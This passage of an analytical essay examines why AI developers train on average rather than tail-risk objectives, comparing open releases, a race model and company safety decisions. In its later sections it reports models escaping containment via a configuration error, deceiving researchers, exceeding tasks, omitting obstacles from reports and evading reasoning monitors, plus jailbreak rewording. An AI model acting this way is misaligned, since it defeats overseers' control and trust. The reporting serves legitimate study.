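In the final stage, charter alignment, the model answered a prompt, and a judge given the charter wrote feedback on how to improve the answer. The same model then used this feedback to assign new probabilities to the words of its original answer, and training taught it to assign those probabilities without the feedback. The team used 8,354 safety-related prompts and kept the stage short to avoid damaging other abilities. The training signal was averaged over these prompts, with no extra weight on the worst violations.

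### Two decisions about mathematics

The team released the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 without charter alignment because that training stage had made the model worse in trial runs, most visibly at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the decline to a mistake. The preference and charter stages had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Training was stable once the team corrected this. Charter alignment improved by 2.4%, coding improved by 1.1%, chat fell by 1.2% and most other abilities stayed the same.

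Anyone who read the results at release would have taken the loss as evidence that alignment reduces capability. Researchers who try an unfamiliar objective, such as CVaR, could similarly blame the method for a fault in the code. The decision did limited harm, because preference tuning had already raised the model's charter alignment by 21.3 points. But it shows that a developer with no product to sell may drop an alignment method because of worse mathematics results.

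The team's second decision was which model should write the feedback. They compared a separate Qwen model with self-reflection, in which the Apertus model criticised its own answers. Self-reflection produced better alignment with the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4% for the Qwen model. But it lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3%, and the team chose the Qwen judge.

A public developer gave up 5.8 points of alignment to avoid a modest loss of capability, 3% in mathematics, and no software fault explains the choice. The competition explanation predicts that companies will choose the same way, but a developer without rivals also has good reasons to do so, because people use these models for mathematics and a slightly better fit with a charter may prevent little harm. The win rate also measures typical answers, so the decision is not direct evidence about severe failures.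 Still, since a non-commercial developer made this choice, the same choice by a company would be weak evidence of competitive pressure.

### A company's recipe for comparison

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, released Mellum 2 with open weights in 2026. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, give its reinforcement learning objective in full, and it is nearly the same as Olmo 3's. It averages over tokens, has no KL penalty and does not divide by the standard deviation. It compares each score with the average of the other answers in the group, instead of the average of all of them:

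$$R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j\Big)$$

With Mellum's 16 answers per prompt, this only multiplies every A_i by 16/15. The two recipes also handle numerical errors and overlong answers differently, but none of these differences involves tail risk.

| Release | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Examples of where safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|
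| Olmo 3 Think | DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model | Average of mostly 0-or-1 scores | Supervised examples, preference pairs |
| Apertus 1.0 | QRPO, average of ranks | None | Charter ratings |
| Apertus 1.5 | DPO on best and worst answers | Average of checked scores | Preference prompts, charter stage (8B only) |
| Mellum 2 | None | Average of checked scores | Supervised examples |

The company's recipe does not differ from the others in whether it includes tail-risk objectives. One would expect a difference if commercial pressure kept these objectives out of training, but a single company's coding model is a weak basis for comparison.

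In an early run of Mellum 2, the version meant to answer briefly began to think aloud, using words such as "wait" and "hmm". JetBrains reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of such words. With this penalty, mathematics answers averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without it. The penalty worked because the habit was frequent and a word list could detect it. Rare, severe harms are also hard to recognise, so the same method is less likely to work on them.

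### How far averages reduced unsafe answers

Developers would have less need for a tail-risk objective if training on averages already removed most failures. AI2 releases a model after every training stage, so outsiders can measure how the failures change. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning. They used 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and 1,200 from the AILuminate test set. Each model answered each request once, and a Claude model judged whether the answer provided real help with the harmful task.

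| Version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after preference tuning | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

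Supervised tuning made by far the largest difference. In the Instruct version, it cut unsafe answers by a factor of 13 on SORRY-Bench and 7 on AILuminate, using an ordinary average loss. A developer who sees these figures may consider it enough to make safety examples a few per cent of the tuning data.

Later training stages reversed some of this improvement. Preference tuning raised the unsafe rate in both versions and on both test sets, and the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it had after supervised tuning. The Olmo team's own tests did not show this setback. The Think model's safety score rose from 65.8 after supervised tuning to 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 at the end. The two evaluations presumably cover different things, but a developer who relied on the Olmo team's tests would see steady progress.

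The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge counted 55.4% of the base model's answers and 24.1% of the final Instruct model's as fulfilling the request, a drop of a little more than half instead of nine-tenths. Small differences mean little, because a second run of the same Instruct model gave 3.9% instead of 3.0%.

AI2 also released RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing this simpler open recipe with the main one helps show what happens without the safety examples. The model trained on general prompts became less safe than the base model, giving unsafe answers 55.7% of the time on SORRY-Bench. The rate fell to 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following, even though that model was trained to satisfy constraints on the form of its answers. Latif and colleagues caution that the versions differ in both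 data and objectives. But the spread suggests that training on averages reduces harmful answers when the data or rewards happen to favour that, and can also increase them.

Training for a targeted average can remove some of the remaining failures. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for an average of safety on harmful requests and helpfulness on harmless ones, using only 30 prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. This was a single training run, and the same Claude model scored responses in both training and testing. If the result holds up, developers can still reduce common failures with an average-based method that needs little data, which gives them less reason to use a more difficult objective.

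All these figures are averages that count an insult the same as usable instructions for a serious crime. They also rely on one answer per request, which will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. Unusual wording can also undo much of the apparent progress. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, fulfilled 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests but 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 ways. That experiment did not include Olmo 3, but it suggests that a low fulfillment rate on plainly worded requests can hide many failures that someone looking for them will find. Adversarial training is the usual way to reduce such failures.

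### Academic methods and training libraries

A missing software feature seems unlikely to explain why the larger teams don't use a method. AI2 maintains its own library for these stages, the Apertus team modified a library called verl, and JetBrains built on NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. All three reworked parts of the training process. Trying the selection step of Risk-Averse RLHF would mainly mean sorting a batch by score and keeping the lowest-scoring part, which is less work than the changes they made.

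Small teams depend more on what a library already offers. TRL, a popular library from Hugging Face, added a preference loss called AOT in 2024. AOT trains a model to make the scores of preferred answers stochastically dominate those of rejected ones. Chittepu and colleagues apply the same idea to harm. AOT compares the two groups at every rank, so it covers the whole distribution but does not single out the tail. Its inclusion suggests that library maintainers are open to objectives that use more than the mean.

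None of the four releases uses Risk-Averse RLHF or any other CVaR method in post-training. Timing explains some of this, since Liu and Chittepu and their colleagues made their proposals in 2026, after Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.0 were released. But the basic CVaR gradient dates from 2014 and group DRO from 2019. Other ideas spread much faster. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a method with a looser upper clip. Olmo 3 used that clip in its objective the same year, and Mellum 2 used it in 2026.

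At least some of the Olmo 3 team knew the methods and their weaknesses, so ignorance is not a good explanation either. The paper's co-authors include Pang Wei Koh, who developed group DRO with Sagawa and colleagues, and Mayee Chen, who led the comparison in which DoReMi often did worse than equal sampling. DAPO raised scores on difficult mathematics, whereas the CVaR methods improved sentiment and toxicity scores on small models. Developers who choose methods by measured gains on the tasks they care about would pick DAPO and ignore the CVaR methods, whether or not they had commercial stakes.

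The reports describe other changes that the teams tried and abandoned, but mention no trial of a tail-risk objective. The recipes therefore support only a weak form of the technical explanation. These developers may have judged the methods too immature to try, but they have not shown that the methods fail.

### Copying, benchmarks and severe harms

Public developers choose their methods only partly independently of commercial ones, which limits what a comparison between the two can show. GRPO comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Olmo team justifies dropping the KL penalty by citing other recent systems, including the commercial model GLM-4.5. The Apertus team took its preference prompts from Olmo 3 and its judges from Alibaba. If commercial pressure steered companies towards optimizing averages, public developers could have adopted the same approach without being under that pressure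 themselves. The two public groups also share so much material that they hardly count as independent cases.

Companies also copy from developers without commercial stakes. JetBrains took part of its mathematics data from Olmo 3, and it cites Olmo 3 among the systems that have "converged on omitting" the KL penalty. A team that copies can still add something of its own. The Goldfish loss and the Swiss charter, for example, did not come from a standard company recipe. A team that wanted a tail-risk stage could have added one in the same way, so copying better explains why averages are the default than why nobody departs from them.

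Public developers also compete, though for reputation instead of sales. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail other models in capability and that Apertus was built to close this gap. The headline table for Olmo 3 compares its largest model with models from Alibaba and Google in mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. It has no row for safety, although a table for the smaller model does. A loss of capability would show in such comparisons, and a public project that falls behind may lose users and future funding. This is a serious objection because developers without customers still face pressure to score well.

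Yet the Apertus developers have accepted some disadvantages in this contest. They excluded text whose owners had opted out of its use by AI developers, even where older collections still contained it, and gave about 40% of the first model's pretraining data to languages other than English. Both choices probably lowered the model's scores on English benchmarks. A team willing to risk lower scores for legal compliance and small languages might also do so for protection against rare disasters, if it believed a method would work. Benchmark prestige is therefore a less complete explanation than the two decisions about mathematics suggest.

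The final objection is that these developers have less reason to worry about severe failures. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters and is much less capable than the leading commercial systems, so its worst answers are probably less dangerous. A developer who expects only mild failures has little use for a tail-risk objective, whether or not it has competitors. The Apertus team did check by hand for severe harms, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, before releasing version 1.5, but it treated them as a matter for testing.

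Open developers cannot rely on filters as companies with closed models can, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters. Any protection they want to provide has to be trained into the model itself. Users can remove some of that protection with further training, which makes it less useful against determined attackers but not against accidental failures in ordinary use. For preventing those failures, a reliable tail-risk objective would be more useful to AI2 or the Apertus team than to a company that can block bad answers on its own servers.

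## Whether competition punishes a loss of capability

Public developers partly copy companies, so evidence for the competition explanation has to come mainly from how companies behave. Customers, leaderboards and rivals seem to affect what companies reward in training and when they release models. But there is no documented case of a company rejecting a tail-risk objective that worked, and in 2026 two leading companies made real sacrifices for safety.

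### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

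A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

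$$s=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\mu}{e\,n}\Big)$$

When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, but five teams each choose s = 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster. They do this even though every team would prefer that all of them be careful.

Rivalry does not lower safety at all if μ is at least e × n, because capabilities then vary so widely that cutting corners adds too little to a team's chance of winning to be worthwhile. Low enmity or a small number of teams has the same effect.

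Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the probability of disaster implied by these formulas.

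| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range μ | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Language model companies are probably closest to the last column, because benchmarks and public releases show roughly how they compare. In that case, a company can take precautions without losing its lead only if it is clearly ahead.

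The model assumes that safety measures work, since each unit of safety (s) removes one unit of risk. We therefore cannot use it to tell whether companies ignore a method because of pressure from rivals or because the method is useless. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all.

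The model also simplifies the prize. A software market has room for several sellers, so losing a round hurts a company less than it hurts a team in the model. But a company may bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster it causes, whereas a team in the model suffers fully.

### When a company would adopt a costly method

A simpler condition fits companies that sell products. A company adopts a safety method if the harm it expects to avoid is larger than the revenue it expects to lose:

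$$E\,p\,H\;>\;\lambda\,c\,R$$

On the left, p is the yearly probability of a disaster, H is what the disaster would cost the company, and E is the fraction of this risk the method removes. On the right, c is the number of benchmark points the model loses because of the method, R is yearly revenue, and λ is the share of revenue the company loses per point. λ is high when competition is fierce, because customers can easily switch to a slightly better model.

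A hypothetical company with revenue of $10 billion has a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost it $20 billion, so its expected loss is $400 million a year.

| Case | E | λ | c | Harm avoided ($ million) | Revenue lost ($ million) | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective method, mild rivalry | 50% | 0.5% | 2 | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Useless method, mild rivalry | 0% | 0.5% | 2 | 0 | 100 | No |
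| Effective method, fierce rivalry | 50% | 3% | 2 | 200 | 600 | No |
| Effective method, mild rivalry, company bears a fifth of the harm | 50% | 0.5% | 2 | 40 | 100 | No |
| Useless method that raises capability | 0% | 0.5% | −1 | 0 | −50 | Yes |

The company rejects the method in three of the five cases, each for a different reason. An outsider who sees only that the company doesn't use the method cannot tell whether the method is useless, competition is intense, or most of the harm would fall on other people. Even a company with few competitors may neglect harm that falls on others.

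The obstacles can also combine. If the company thinks the method has only a one in ten chance of working as claimed, the expected value of E falls from 50% to 5%, and the expected harm avoided falls to $20 million. Mild rivalry is then enough to stop the company from adopting the method, even though it would adopt a proven one.

A rule that binds all companies would help distinguish the cases. If rivals had to accept the same loss of capability, few customers would leave and λ would fall. This company would adopt an effective method once λ dropped below 1%, but no drop in λ could make a useless and costly method worthwhile. A company that refuses to act alone but supports a common rule therefore gives better evidence of competitive pressure than one that does nothing.

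### Refusals and user approval

Refusals are a drawback of safety training that users notice immediately. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post about safety methods that raise capability, calls refusals a common complaint about what language models can do. Such complaints give a company a reason to make its model refuse less, but they don't show how many customers would leave if it didn't.

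OpenAI's most recent changes go partly in the other direction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the two models. OpenAI adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It planned to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a separately approved group of users.

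Selective access of this kind lowers the commercial cost of caution, because the customers who most need a capability can still get it. It also has little to do with tail-risk objectives, because a developer can change how often a model refuses by changing the training examples or adding a filter, while the training objective remains an average.

A release from April 2025 is more relevant because it involved the rewards used in training. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting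 sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

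This case supports part of the competition explanation. OpenAI included ordinary users' approval in the training objective and gave it more weight than experts' doubts when deciding whether to release the model. But OpenAI's account does not mention rivals, and a company without rivals would also want to please its users. The account puts more emphasis on poor measurement, which fits the technical explanation better.

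User tests are particularly poor at detecting rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including a user the update harms.

A tail-risk objective based on the same ratings might not have helped. When the model endorses a user's delusion or reckless plan, the user may well give a thumbs-up, so the answer would not be among the lowest-rated ones that the objective targets. OpenAI responded by promising to block releases over problems such as deception and hallucination (confident false statements), even if user tests looked good. This changes the conditions for release but leaves open how OpenAI would train the model.

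### Scoring that rewards guessing

Leaderboards can make a safer model look less capable than it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

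Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 52 and the cautious one would still score 70. The cautious model appears less capable because of the scoring rule, but the company selling it would still rank second on the usual leaderboard.

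Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they think "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

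$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 points under ordinary scoring and 0.6 if t = 0.5. At t = 0.9 it would expect to lose a point, so it should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight next to the many tests that reward guessing.

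This is good evidence that the measure companies compete on can discourage caution. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they presumably understood the incentives well. But they prove only that guessing is the best strategy for such a test, and don't measure how much companies change their training to do well on it.

The same kind of scoring also appears in training. Olmo 3, for example, was trained with a reward of 1 or 0 for mathematics answers, although its developer sells nothing. Adding a penalty for wrong answers would take little new mathematics, and the objective could still be an average, so the difficulties with CVaR gradients cannot explain why the penalty is missing. Leaderboards seem a more likely reason, and they affect developers with and without customers.

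Choosing the penalty is harder. Kalai and colleagues write that it would ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their framework treats all errors as equally serious. A better scoring rule could therefore reduce confident mistakes in general without penalizing the disastrous ones more heavily.

Fairer benchmarks might not remove the commercial cost either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. If paying customers share it, they may leave a model that often says "I don't know", even if it scores well on a reformed leaderboard. But businesses might pay more for a model whose answers they can trust.

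*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, a limit that would apply even without competition. It also cites evidence that larger models can judge their own uncertainty reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Developers who want to reward honest uncertainty could therefore build on this ability, even if they cannot eliminate every error.

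### Promises to slow down

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing a safety commitment in response to its rivals. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

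Anthropic took a similar position when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to develop better AI faster. This position fits the adoption condition, which predicts that a company under competitive pressure will support a common slowdown but refuse to slow down alone.

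The filing describes commercial risks on both sides. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports warnings that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures and that managing safety poorly could damage Anthropic's brand and financial results. The first warning concerns λ in the adoption condition, and the second concerns H. Both are weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter notes that long lists are common in such filings.

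Anthropic's sales figures give a rough idea of how customers respond to a weaker product. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, which thezvi considers a slowdown by the company's standards. He attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions data-retention issues with one model and possible seasonal effects. If he is right, customers react quickly to relative quality. But 45% growth in a quarter hardly suggests that a small loss of capability would be ruinous.

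All this evidence concerns the pace of development. A pause stops work on a new model, while a tail-risk objective might slow training or lower benchmark scores by a few points. A company could reasonably refuse to pause while its competitors continue and still be willing to change its objective.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies nonetheless paused or stopped some of their training in 2026. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI also paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that month, and in September it stopped training its most capable models altogether.

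OpenAI's September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred the models in training from the internet. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

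Eleven days is about 3% of a year, so the sacrifice was modest, but OpenAI accepted it while its rivals could continue. The strictest form of the competition explanation, that companies will accept no loss at all, is therefore wrong. The case is still consistent with a weaker form, in which companies accept short delays after an alarming incident but resist lasting losses in performance. An incident also raises a company's estimate of p and H, so the company may take precautions it would have rejected a month earlier.

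Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected to release the model in October. It was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

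OpenAI withheld a more capable model because of how it behaved. This was partly a refusal to sell a defective product, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. The commercial sacrifice was therefore smaller than the model's capability suggests, and a company concerned only with profit might have done the same.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came nearly two months after the company held back GPT-6.1, and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also leads with better results at lower cost.

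GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly behave better than GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released. In the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a little worrying, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it communicated about its work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since these comparisons are with GPT-6.

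OpenAI strengthened its safeguards around the model by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behavior and tightening the containment of models in training. Competitive pressure could explain why it released the model after two months without a clearer improvement in the model's own conduct. The difficulty of training better conduct could also explain this, since a longer delay might not have solved that problem.

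None of these events tested a tail-risk objective. The pauses affected when training ran, the shelved release affected which model customers could buy, and the new restrictions affected what models could reach and who was watching them. The events show that companies facing competition will accept some disadvantages for the sake of safety, but not whether a company would accept a lasting disadvantage built into the objective itself.

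### Safety methods that raise capability

Competition can also favor a safety method. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some methods make a model both safer and more useful, so that companies have to adopt them to keep up. Its main example is RLHF, which leading developers all use to some degree, probably less out of concern about catastrophe than because people find the resulting models much more useful.

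The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that safety training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The CVaR fine-tuning experiments all used models below that size, so if tail-risk training follows the same pattern, they may overstate how much capability larger models would lose. But the safety training was RLHF, which optimizes the average reward across answers, so its success on large models is only weak evidence about an objective that concentrates on the worst answers.

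Process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, is the other main example. According to the post, it improved both the capability and the safety of OpenAI's o1 models, including a fourfold improvement on a difficult jailbreak test. The o1 models differed from earlier ones in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from rewarding individual steps.

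A commenter on the post objects that human raters in RLHF reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and the helpfulness part may produce all of the gain in capability. A developer that told its raters to ignore harm might get an even more capable model. If so, training for harmlessness still reduces capability, and the popularity of RLHF shows only that the two parts together are worth using.

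Another commenter points out that safety work can improve AI systems on average while a safe powerful system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Competing companies would then adopt the parts of safety research that help sales and neglect the rest. They could easily neglect protection against very rare disasters, because customers would hardly ever notice it.

If risk-averse fine-tuning improved large models on the tasks customers pay for, as it did small models on sentiment and toxicity tasks, competition would push companies to use it. Companies probably either doubt that the gains would carry over to large models or have never checked.

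## Robust methods that companies have adopted

Companies have already used several robust methods in commercial models. Each confirmed case gives bad outcomes extra weight, searches for them or blocks them, but none trains a language model on CVaR or a worst-group loss. Most of these methods cost little and made a product easier to sell. In most cases the developer could also find the failures and check whether training had removed them.

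### A safety score that overrides helpfulness

Meta used a simple threshold in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the tension between the two aims might confuse a single one. Reinforcement learning then used one score for each answer:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety risk, or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

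Here R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety receives 0.1, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. Helpfulness therefore cannot make up for harm in an answer whose safety score is below the threshold.

Meta then replaced each score R with log(R/(1 − R)) and rescaled the results. This stretches both ends of the scale. Before rescaling, raising a score from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.4 units, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2. Very low scores therefore count for more than they would on the original scale, although a low score may reflect the reward model's confidence more than the severity of the harm.

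On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the safety threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If a prompt was untagged, training would have scored the other 45% on helpfulness alone, so the rule depended heavily on accurate tagging. The objective was still the average score minus a KL penalty, so good answers to some prompts could offset a terrible answer to another.

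### Averaging the scorers instead of taking the worst

A reward model can misjudge an answer, so a cautious developer might train several and use the lowest of their scores. *DMoERM* (2024) sets this rule beside the ordinary average:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i$$

Some methods score an answer with several reward models and keep only the lowest score. This resembles distributionally robust optimization (DRO), with a set of reward models in place of a set of data distributions. If five reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.7, but this rule gives the answer 0.1.

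Google chose a method that is related to the first rule but takes less computation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among its training methods. The developer trains several reward models and averages their parameters into a single model, which scores every answer. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes this as a way to make groups of reward models more efficient and more robust. It compared one model averaged from six with groups of five models that each score every answer.

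Averaging the parameters of linear models gives exactly the average score, so the lone 0.1 in the example would be diluted in the same way. This is only approximately true for deep networks. The merged model smooths out the quirks of individual scorers but gives no priority to the most pessimistic one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests, but does not confirm, that Google still uses the method.

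Some evidence suggests that pessimism would have added little. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared the average of several reward models with a pessimistic rule that subtracts their standard deviation from the average. At one moderate KL penalty, the pessimistic rule scored 1.585 with the smallest reward models, against 1.503 for the average. With the largest, it scored 2.118, against 2.148 for the average. Averaging reward models that had been pretrained separately scored higher than both methods at each size, at 1.750 and 2.196. A developer with no rivals could reasonably have made the same choice as Google based on these results.

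### Penalising severe violations more

OpenAI changed the safety reward itself for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score the answer instead:

$$r = h\times s$$

The helpfulness score h runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for safe alternatives as well as direct answers. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows OpenAI's policy, between 0 and 1 for a minor violation, and 0 for a severe one, so an answer that severely violates the policy gets no reward, however useful it is.

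The researchers compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT, the new reward improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe.

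Human reviewers found a similar pattern on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, and the share they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. They preferred the new version for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. These preferences are better evidence of usefulness than the automated helpfulness score, which rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. That scale gives a flat refusal 1 and safety advice 2, so replacing refusals with advice adds a point almost by definition.

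The gap was wider between the released models. On 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, so the new reward may explain only part of the difference.

The reward still differs from a tail-risk objective because training maximises its average. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 but is a severe violation one time in ten, while a cautious answer always scores 0.6.

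| Answer | Average reward | CVaR, alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on the average favours the full answer. Under the same objective, this preference would reverse only if the severe violation scored below −3, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer with a good estimate of how harmful each violation is could use large negative scores and keep averaging. That might remove much of the need for CVaR, but developers have found it hard to agree on the severity scores this would require.

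OpenAI gave up little to adopt this method. Users received more help and fewer bare refusals, so a company that cared only about sales could have made the same change.

### Training agents against attacks

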